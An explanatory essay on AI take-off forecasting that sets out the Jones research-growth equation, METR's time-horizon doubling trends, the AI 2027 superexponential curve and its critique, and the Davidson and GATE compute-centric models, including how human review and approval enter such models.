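# Exponential and superexponential take-off models in AI forecasting, and what they assume about human involvement

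## How research effort becomes a growth curve

Take-off models use equations to forecast how fast artificial intelligence will improve once AI systems do much of AI research. That research consists of proposing new training methods, writing the code to try them, running the experiments and interpreting the results. For most of the field's history, people did all of it. If AI systems take it over, progress could continue at its old percentage rate, speed up with each improvement, or jump once and then taper off as the easy discoveries run out. A model's forecast depends on its builder's assumptions about research productivity and the work that remains for people.

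Growth is exponential when a quantity rises at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. It is superexponential when the percentage rate keeps rising, so doublings get shorter. Singular growth is superexponential growth whose equations reach infinity at a finite date; hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anybody in the field expects a literal infinity. Ord takes such a date as a sign that some effect missing from the equations must take over before then, as physicists often do with singularities in their own models.

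### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a still better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

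Good established that there is a loop, but he did not ask how much each pass through it yields, or whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. If each new machine is twice as good at research as its predecessor, but the next improvement takes three times as much research, progress slows. Economists call this diminishing returns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's "unquestionably" and object that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

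In a toy model from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and an infinite number of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

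### The Jones equation

The standard way to write this down comes from growth economics. Several models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. He proposed a modified model, whose central equation most take-off models now borrow:

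Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's setting, A is the economy's stock of ideas, or its level of technology. In AI forecasting, it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which is how much AI capability or AI work a fixed amount of computing yields, relative to a starting year. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, a doubling in efficiency about every nine months. Ȧ is the change in A per unit of time, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is to begin with.

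The exponent λ accounts for the effort that researchers lose to duplicated work and coordination. Because of these losses, doubling the number of researchers working at one time usually less than doubles their output. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number raises output by about 52%, compared with 100% if λ is 1.

The exponent β covers ideas getting harder to find, and its meaning is clearest after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

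Ȧ/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Every time A doubles, the growth rate that a given staff can achieve drops by a factor of 2^β, or about 29% when β = 0.5. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help later researchers, so the same staff adds a larger absolute amount to A each year. But that amount grows more slowly than A, so the percentage growth rate still falls.

### Why a growing workforce looks like a law of nature

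If L is fixed, the equation cannot produce even exponential growth, because each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. The size of this slowdown depends heavily on the field. Taking λ = 1, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a β of about 0.2 for the density of transistors on computer chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. With a fixed research staff, each doubling of chip density would take about 15% longer than the one before, and each doubling of the economy's technology would take about eight times as long as the one before.

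The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a regularity known as Moore's law. Jones reports, from a study he wrote with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, that by the end of the period a doubling took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s. The extra effort only kept the growth rate steady. If ideas had not been getting harder to find, it would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast.

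For the growth rate of A to stay constant in this equation, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. If research labour grows at n per cent a year, the growth rate of technology therefore settles at λn/β per cent a year. For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort growing at 4 per cent a year (rounded down from an estimate of 4.3 per cent for 1930 to 2015). These values give productivity growth of 1.25 per cent a year.

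The ratio λ/β matters enough to have its own letter, r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research input buys. To see why, add up the equation over time, as Jones does in an appendix:

A^β = A₀^β + βδ ∫ L^λ dt

The integral is the total research done so far, discounted for duplication. If the workforce has been growing at a steady rate for a while, the integral grows in proportion to L^λ and the undiscounted total grows in proportion to L, so A grows in proportion to the undiscounted total raised to the power r = λ/β. Forecasters like r because they can estimate it from the period when people still did the research, by comparing how fast efficiency improved with how fast the effort grew. Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

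### Replacing the researchers

Suppose that AI can now do everything a human researcher does. The amount of research labour is then the computing available to run AI researchers, C, times the amount of AI work each unit of computing yields, which is A again:

L = C · A

Substituting this into the Jones equation gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and, as a percentage rate,

Ȧ/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

A now acts on its own growth rate twice. A higher A makes the next idea harder to find, which pulls the rate down through β, and it also enlarges the workforce, which pushes the rate up through λ. With C fixed, everything depends on which exponent is bigger:

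- If r is below 1 (λ smaller than β), the growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress fizzles, though it never stops entirely.
- If r equals 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate climbs as A rises, doublings shorten, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

Forecasters call the case with r above 1 a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) derives the same threshold, λ > β, from the same equation. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. His threshold is also 1, and the two conditions are equivalent, but his values of r are not interchangeable with the ones used here. In this equation every superexponential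 path is also singular, but Ord shows that this comes from raising A to a fixed power and that other equations allow superexponential growth without a singularity.

Neither C nor δ appears in the threshold. At λ = 0.6, doubling the chips makes progress about 52% faster at every level of A, but it does not prevent a fizzle. Similarly, progress can speed up dramatically when a very large number of AI researchers first replaces a few thousand people, but this jump does not determine whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards.

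The substitution L = C·A also assumes that AI becomes more efficient to run but never smarter. Ord says it describes an "efficiency explosion" and would prefer a model of intelligence itself. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more capable. But the equation also omits experimental compute, the computing that researchers use to test ideas, which could make it overestimate growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* sets aside bottlenecks from computing and data for simplicity. L = C·A also requires the efficiency of *running* an AI system, whereas most of the historical measurements, as Forethought acknowledges, concern the efficiency of *training* one.

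### A worked example

Take a first doubling of six months, which is close to Forethought's 2025 estimate for the efficiency of AI software, and set λ = 0.6. Each doubling lasts 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. When that factor is below 1 the doublings form a shrinking geometric series, and the total time for all of them is six months divided by 1 − 2^(β−λ). Four values of β give very different futures:

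| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Gain after two years | Time to ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Total time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 11-fold | 100 months | no limit |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 16-fold | 60 months | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 23-fold | 45 months | 90 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | 103-fold | 28 months | 32 months |

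At r = 1.2, growth is technically explosive, with a singularity about seven and a half years out, but for a long time it looks close to exponential. After two years it has produced a 23-fold gain, compared with 16-fold under plain exponential growth, and the fourth doubling takes 4.9 months instead of six. The doubling time halves only after ten doublings. With ordinary measurement error, an observer could easily mistake this for a steady trend, and the acceleration would become unmistakable only well into the fourth year. Much of the debate is about whether r exceeds 1, which determines whether growth speeds up or slows down but gives little indication of how much.

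The size of the change in doubling time depends on the gap λ − β, which equals λ(1 − 1/r). Two forecasters can therefore agree on r and disagree about dates. With r = 2, the doublings take 32 months in total if λ = 0.6, and about 20 if no work is duplicated (λ = 1, β = 0.5).

Progress can still be rapid when r is below 1. Forethought considers a case with r = 0.7 in which the arrival of AI researchers has already cut the doubling time to a month. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, at about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

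All of these sums assume that β and λ stay constant forever, which is impossible. Forethought points out that r must fall to zero once a fixed set of chips is being used about as well as physics allows. Nobody knows how far off that point is. Since the later doublings may never happen, the total of 90 months is best read as describing how quickly the early doublings shorten.

### Four ways people enter a model

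So far, people have appeared in the model as L and then dropped out. In real forecasts, they can have several roles at once. They may supply the labour that produces progress, do the tasks AI cannot yet do, contribute to a trend through headcount growth that is not modelled separately, or act as reviewers who decide when the next step may begin.

**Labour.** The Jones equation treats human researchers only as an amount of labour. Ord notes that L = C·A assumes there is *only* AI labour, and that a mixture is possible. The simplest mixture adds a fixed human staff H, so that L = H + C·A, and an hour of AI work replaces an hour of human work. The feedback is then weaker at first. If AI supplies half the labour, doubling A raises the total by only 50%. Growth starts to accelerate once the AI share of the labour passes 1/r, which is 50% when r = 2 and about 83% when r = 1.2. Acceleration can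 therefore begin while people are still doing much of the research, and their remaining work neither prevents it nor affects it much.

**Tasks AI cannot yet do.** That arithmetic fails if AI cannot do some of the work at all. If one week of a ten-week research project needs a human, infinitely fast AI can shorten the project only to one week, however many copies are running. Economists measure how close a case is to this extreme with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

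Jones's 2021 treatment shows how much depends on whether machine work can make up for scarce human work. He first assumes that it can (σ = 1) and, in a version with λ = 1, finds a singularity once the automated share of research tasks reaches β. If β were two-thirds, automating two-thirds of research would be enough. But he notes that computers, lasers and the internet have been automating parts of research for a century, and American growth has not risen. Perhaps growth would have fallen without them, or perhaps the tasks left to people hold everything else back, an explanation he has since developed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls such tasks weak links. A computer inverts a matrix at once, but a person must still decide which matrix is worth inverting, and growth takes off only after the vast majority of the weak links have gone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence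 Explosion* (2026) reaches a related result with human labour fixed, finding that acceleration requires gains in efficiency to meet one condition and gains in capability to meet another. Greater efficiency makes it cheaper to run more copies of an AI system, but extra copies do not help with work that none of them can do.

**Extending a trend assumes growing research effort.** A forecaster who extends a straight line through past progress on a logarithmic chart assumes that research effort will keep growing, perhaps without realising it. The Moore's law trend, for example, included an 18-fold rise in effort. The same holds for AI. If r is 1.2, as in the worked example, and people do all the research, research labour would have to more than triple every year to keep efficiency doubling every six months. No company can hire at that rate for long, so extending the trend assumes either an implausible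 amount of recruitment or AI labour that grows just fast enough to replace it. A slowdown in recruitment would also slow progress, even with no change in the technology. Jones found that research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from then until 2018. In his model, a permanent slowdown of that kind lowers long-run growth by the same proportion.

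People can also affect the pace of progress without doing research, because someone has to approve a training run, read the results of a safety test or decide that a new system may work on its successor. The Jones equation has no term for this, so a modeller who wants to include it has to add a waiting time or a cap on the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues allow for it by defining research as automatable when AI matches human researchers at equal cost, even if regulation or slow adoption keeps it from being automated. Proposals for such limits are fairly concrete. Forethought suggests that companies commit in advance not to exceed a set pace of software progress, such as five times the recent one, unless they have protections that include outside approval of high-stakes decisions. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses.

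Reviewers could make growth exponential even if r is not exactly 1. This regime seems the least likely of the three because an r of exactly 1 would be a coincidence. But Forethought raises the possibility that people would keep growth close to exponential by putting up barriers when progress felt too fast and taking them down when it felt too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Estimates of λ and β based on the resulting curve would then be wrong, because the reviewers would have caused its exponential shape.

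## Extending the trend in task length: steady doublings or shortening ones

Forecasters can extrapolate from past AI performance instead of using the research equation. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR tracks each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model has a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. If the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, forecasters can estimate when AI should manage a month-long or year-long programming project, and some forecasts start their take-off from such a date. That date can move by years depending on whether later doublings take as long as earlier ones.

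### How METR measures a time horizon

METR assembled a suite of tasks from software engineering and machine-learning research. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than a working day. People with relevant expertise attempted many of these tasks against the clock, and METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as a task's length. For the rest it estimates a length. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results:

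p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and s sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. Forecasters who care about reliability often use the 80% horizon instead, which is much shorter. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum. A curve through those two points gives GPT-5 about a one-in-eight chance of completing a task that takes a person 23 hours.

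The horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and a model may need only minutes for a two-hour task. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line.

### Doubling times in 2025 and 2026

METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The doubling time depends on both the suite and the starting year:

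| Models released | First suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the first suite's figures for the three oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth becomes faster down both columns. But the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days mainly because the tasks changed. On the revised suite, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR says that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The new estimate of 131 days is only just inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days.

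METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models reached task lengths of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The new doubling time is much shorter than the original seven months but longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for models since 2024, so the published estimates have not shortened every time.

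METR acknowledges that its measurements are rough at the top of the range. In January it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra explains that the model could do nearly everything in the suite, so few tasks remained that could distinguish a very good model from an even better one.

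The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes results from two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results matter for take-off because AI research includes choosing what to study, and no automatic test can score that choice when a researcher makes it.

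The doubling time is more robust than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check also could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

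### The curve in the AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote the timelines forecast behind it. One of their two methods extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes until it was long enough for AI to replace a company's research programmers. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later one took the same time in the exponential version or 10% less time than the one before in the superexponential version.

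With a first doubling of T₀ and each later one shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1−α))

For α = 0.1 the exponent is about −6.6. The bracket reaches zero at t = T₀/α, or 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite. This is the same kind of singular growth as in the Jones equation with r above 1. If λ is 0.6, doublings that each take 10% less time than the last correspond to an r of about 1.3. But in the Jones equation doublings shorten because AI adds to the research workforce, whereas here the forecasters assumed they would shorten even without AI's help. They then added a separate speed-up for AI's contribution to research, so even their "exponential" version eventually grew superexponentially.

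The choice of curve does a surprising amount of work. Jurkovic thought that a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough for full coding automation, and Lifland thought it would take ten years. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, and leaving out the separate speed-up, their central values give these waiting times from the start of the forecast:

| Horizon needed | Every doubling 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
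|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' estimates of how capable the AI must be differed by a factor of 80. This difference shifts the forecast date by more than two years if the doublings are steady, but by about eight months if they shorten, because the curve is by then so steep that almost any target falls close to the same date.

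### Why the doublings might shorten

Lifland's main argument for shortening doublings is that steady ones would never produce an infinite horizon. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on a podcast about AI safety, he imagines an AI that would be a heavy favourite against the best human at tasks of every length. Its horizon would be infinite because it would succeed more than half the time however long the task. If such an AI will exist one day, the trend has to bend upwards first, and Lifland thinks a gradual bend is more likely than a sudden jump. He expects later models' success rates to drop less as tasks get longer, but says that this does not seem to be happening yet.

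A toy model, which the forecasters put to a sceptical reader in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, makes the argument more exact. (The Project is the group behind AI 2027.) Suppose that the quality of work rises in a straight line with the time spent on it. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but it gains less from each further hour than a person does. The person catches up after

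t* = (a₀ − b₀) / (b − a)

where a₀ and b₀ are what the AI and the person can do immediately, and a and b are what each gains per hour. The catching-up time t* plays the part of the horizon, and it goes to infinity as a approaches b.

Even if one accepts the model, the shape of the trend depends on how the gap b − a closes. If the AI's head start stays fixed and the gap shrinks by the same amount every month, each doubling of the horizon takes half as long as the last, which is a much sharper acceleration than any in AI 2027. If the gap halves every few months, the horizon doubles at regular intervals forever and the AI never catches up. The argument for an infinite horizon assumes that the gap will reach zero, but doesn't establish when.

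The reader, a physicist, did not accept the straight lines, arguing that people and machines both gain less and less from extra time and that any finite system eventually reaches a ceiling. Chess engines have been far better than human players for years, yet their ratings are still finite. On this view, an AI with 80% reliability on ten-year tasks is already superhuman, since few engineers spend more than ten years of a career programming, and a plain exponential could pass that point without its doubling time getting shorter.

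The argument for infinite horizons also depends on how a horizon is defined. METR measures whether a model succeeds at a task, not whether it does better than a person, so a model that fails a little more often as tasks get longer can have a finite horizon even if people fail more often than it does. The AI 2027 forecast acknowledged that horizons might never become infinite under METR's definition. Lifland now counts a success only if the AI works at least as efficiently as a person, and assumes that the person would always finish eventually. This makes the argument cleaner, but he is no longer forecasting quite the same quantity that METR measures.

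His second argument is that as tasks get longer, extending them further should require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks may mean learning many unrelated things, but someone who can run a hundred-year project already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and change course, so a five-hundred-year project should demand little that is new. The original forecast's guess was that the step from a week to a year might be about half as hard as the step from an hour to a week, which is roughly what a 10% reduction per doubling implies.

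Lifland originally gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to something slower. He told AXRP that he had found the case for superexponential growth persuasive but poorly supported by data, and knew that others disagreed. In the group's newer model, he gives superexponential growth a 90% probability, with a wide range for how quickly the doubling times shorten. He based that range mostly on his own sense of how hard various jumps in task length would be, and partly on fit to past data.

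### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the forecast and its code. The rate at which doublings shortened affected the result more than almost anything else, yet the original simulation fixed it at 10%, with no uncertainty and no stated reason. Worse, the horizon becomes infinite after a time T₀/α, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a loss of about 36 doublings, the median arrival of the superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in the middle of 2026.

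titotal then showed how little the data constrained the choice. METR's chart had 11 points. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched about equally well. One was the AI 2027 type, with its parameters fitted to the data, and it became infinite by 2030. In the other, the growth rate rose without any singularity, and the horizon in 2030 was a few months. METR had declined to fit anything more elaborate than an exponential, and titotal thought that was right.

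When applied to past years, the forecast's formula for the separate speed-up from AI assistance implied that AI progress was about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. This is more than Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools sped up progress by 3 to 30 per cent over that period.

The objection to the skills argument is weaker because it answers one intuition with another. titotal suspected that longer tasks would be *harder* for language models because they can learn from plenty of tutorials for week-long jobs but few records of a year's work.

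Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and accepted that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical path. They also agreed that their choice of superexponential function was "fairly arbitrary". But they thought titotal's alternative was less plausible than their own, and believed their forecast was the least bad one available. They defended using judgement to estimate factors nobody had measured, arguing that leaving a factor out amounts to assuming it has no effect.

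An updated version of the model gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland wrote that someone who accepted the rest of the model, but was very confident that growth had no built-in superexponential tendency, should give that outcome a significantly lower chance, though still above 10 per cent.

The eleven points in the 2025 data were not enough to distinguish an infinite horizon from one of a few months, so titotal was right on that narrow question. The forecasters reply that they never expected the data to settle it. That is reasonable for a statement of belief, but it means the superexponential half of the forecast depends on the two arguments about skills and infinity. The forecasters do seem to have moved towards titotal's view of the speed-up. A reader's summary on the AI Futures Project's blog attributes the newer model's later dates to more conservative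 estimates of how much AI helps before full automation, and Kokotajlo did not dispute it.

### The curves against later measurements

Early comparisons tested AI 2027 against a graph that its forecasters had disowned. The graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, so when GPT-5 arrived with a horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread called this strong evidence against AI 2027. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, steady and shortening doublings both give about 28 minutes in August. GPT-5's result was close to both, so it couldn't be used to choose between them.

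The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it would have grown to about 7 hours under METR's original seven-month doubling time, about 22 hours under the forecasters' steady 4.5-month doubling time, and about 48 hours under their shortening doubling times. By then, Kinniment and colleagues had reported horizons of up to 27 hours.

titotal had advised using the long-run doubling time, in case the recent speed-up was a blip. That advice has aged badly, and the forecasters were right to trust the faster pace. The result says much less about whether doublings are shortening. It is nearer to the steady curve, but METR measured it on new tasks, and an error of 2.3-fold in the horizon would cover both 22 and 48. By March 2027 the two curves will be at about 40 and 150 hours, too far apart for an error of that size to hide, provided METR can build and time tasks that take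 a person a month.

The drop in doubling time from seven months to under four could reflect continued shortening or a single change of pace, since both would produce much the same figures. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, compared with 210 historically. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, describes a shift from roughly threefold growth a year before 2024 to tenfold, and attributes it to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase this training quickly while it was a small part of their computing, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. The analysis therefore expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's 3.6-month doubling time is still tenfold growth a year, so growth has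 not yet slowed or clearly exceeded the new rate.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, fits that explanation. It found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no similar acceleration on a machine-learning benchmark without external tools, though it had little earlier data to compare with.

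Measuring tasks by human time may exaggerate the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of about an hour. The leading models therefore crossed this easier range in the same years that the trend seemed to accelerate. Outside that range, Fithian found a nearly straight line, with no sign so far that each further doubling gets easier. Lifland's argument about skills mostly concerns tasks that take years or centuries, which nobody has tested.

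It is less clear how well the benchmark represents ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, and finds the extrapolations more than thirty times too long at 80% success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets a separate METR study of Anthropic as showing that research has sped up about twofold, which is several months ahead of AI 2027. They may both be right, since a company can gain a lot of speed from AI that still fails at most long, messy tasks.

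### The growth in staff and computing behind the line

METR's line, like the Moore's law trend, rose while the effort behind it was growing. The leading companies were multiplying their computing and research staff. Lifland told AXRP that Anthropic's research headcount had been perhaps tripling every year, and that neither this nor the growth in investment and chip production could continue into the 2030s. Anyone who extends the line by date assumes that computing and research staff will keep growing at the old pace, or that AI labour will make up the difference. The original AI 2027 method let AI speed up work on algorithms but kept the contribution from computing at its old pace throughout.

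Lifland's newer model plots the horizon against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms and data. The forecaster must separately forecast how fast it will grow. If its growth rate halved, a doubling of the horizon that now takes 3.6 months would take 7.2. If each doubling were 10% shorter than the last, the doubling time would return to 3.6 months only after six or seven doublings, when the horizon would have risen from 27 hours to more than a working year. A superexponential trend in effective compute can therefore look like a slowdown over calendar time for quite a while, unless AI systems are by then doing enough of the research to replace the lost growth in effective compute.

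People also affect the chart by deciding when to release a model, because METR plots horizons by public release date. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after its main training ended, and xAI's Grok 3 about one month after. The AI 2027 forecast originally gave these shrinking delays as a reason to expect superexponential growth. But titotal pointed out that if older models sat finished for longer, their points belong further to the left, which makes the true trend flatter than the charted one. The forecasters agreed and withdrew the argument. If companies began to hold models back for longer safety reviews, the public trend would flatten for a time, even if their unreleased models were improving as fast as before.

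## Models in which chips, spending and the wider economy also feed back

METR's upward trend continued partly because companies bought more chips each year and chipmakers kept improving them. A model that holds computing power fixed leaves out both. Letting it grow adds two more feedback loops. AI can help design better chips, and AI that does useful work earns money, some of which pays for more chips and research.

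### From a fifth of the tasks to all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. The question is about what AI could do, and employers might take years longer to put it to use. Epoch AI coded the model and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets readers rerun it with their own numbers.

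In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson assumes that capability rises continuously with effective compute, as developers use more training compute and improve their algorithms. If effective compute must grow by a factor G between the 20% point and the 100% point, and grows by a steady factor g each year, the take-off lasts

log G / log g years.

*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Davidson's central forecast as a take-off of about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. To close a 10,000-fold gap in three years, for example, effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year. At that pace, a 100-fold gap would take 18 months and a million-fold gap four and a half years. Nobody has measured the gap, and that uncertainty alone leaves a wide range of possible take-off lengths.

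Unless AI speeds up the research, chips and algorithms improve much more slowly than that. *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, starts with chip efficiency growing at 27.5% a year and algorithmic efficiency at 70%. With continuous compounding, the two together improve about 2.7-fold a year. Spending on the largest training run would then have to grow eightfold a year to supply the rest of a 22-fold annual rise.

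In Davidson's model, more capable AI attracts more investment and takes over part of the research on algorithms and chips. He estimated the returns to research on computing per dollar, r, at about 5.2 (range 4.3 to 7.1), using data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. That is far above 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, but a better chip design doesn't improve the chips already in data centres, so someone has to manufacture and pay for new ones.

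### Adding AI workers to a human workforce

In Davidson's model people still do whatever AI cannot, in research as well as in the wider economy, so the model needs a rule for combining the two kinds of work. Davidson and the builders of GATE both use a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. GATE's version starts by dividing all labour into a continuous range of equally important tasks. If Tᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, total effective labour is

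T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

An elasticity σ below 1, the bottleneck case, makes ρ negative.

Now suppose AI can do a share f of the tasks. Spread N AI workers evenly over that share and move all L people to the rest. Each automated task gets N/f workers and each remaining task gets L/(1 − f), which gives

T = [f (N/f)^ρ + (1 − f)(L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

As N grows, the first term inside the brackets shrinks towards zero, because ρ is negative. Total labour therefore approaches a ceiling:

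T → L (1 − f)^((1−ρ)/ρ).

GATE's default is ρ = −0.65, or σ of about 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks and there are as many AI workers as people, effective labour doubles. Ten times as many AI workers would raise it to 4.3 times its original level, a hundred times as many to 5.4, and an infinite number to only 5.8.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling on labour if people change tasks | Ceiling if they cannot |
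|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

Only a more capable AI can replace the remaining people. It does so by raising f, and the ceiling rises steeply as f approaches 1. A model of this kind can therefore include strong bottlenecks and still forecast very fast growth, as long as the number of tasks that need people keeps falling.

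The value of ρ is less certain than these calculations suggest. GATE bases it on economy-wide estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87, roughly averaging the two ends. But the equation needs the elasticity between individual tasks, including tasks that no machine has ever done, and it holds that elasticity constant throughout the transition. GATE acknowledges that the real pattern is probably more complex and likely to change over time.

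### GATE and the economy that pays for the chips

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has three modules. The first turns spending into effective compute. The second determines which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers the available computing can run. In the third, AI workers, people and capital produce the world's output, part of which pays for more computing and research. An imaginary planner makes all the spending decisions to maximise people's consumption over the long run. In *GATE review*, the economist Ben Golub considered the combination of these parts the model's main contribution.

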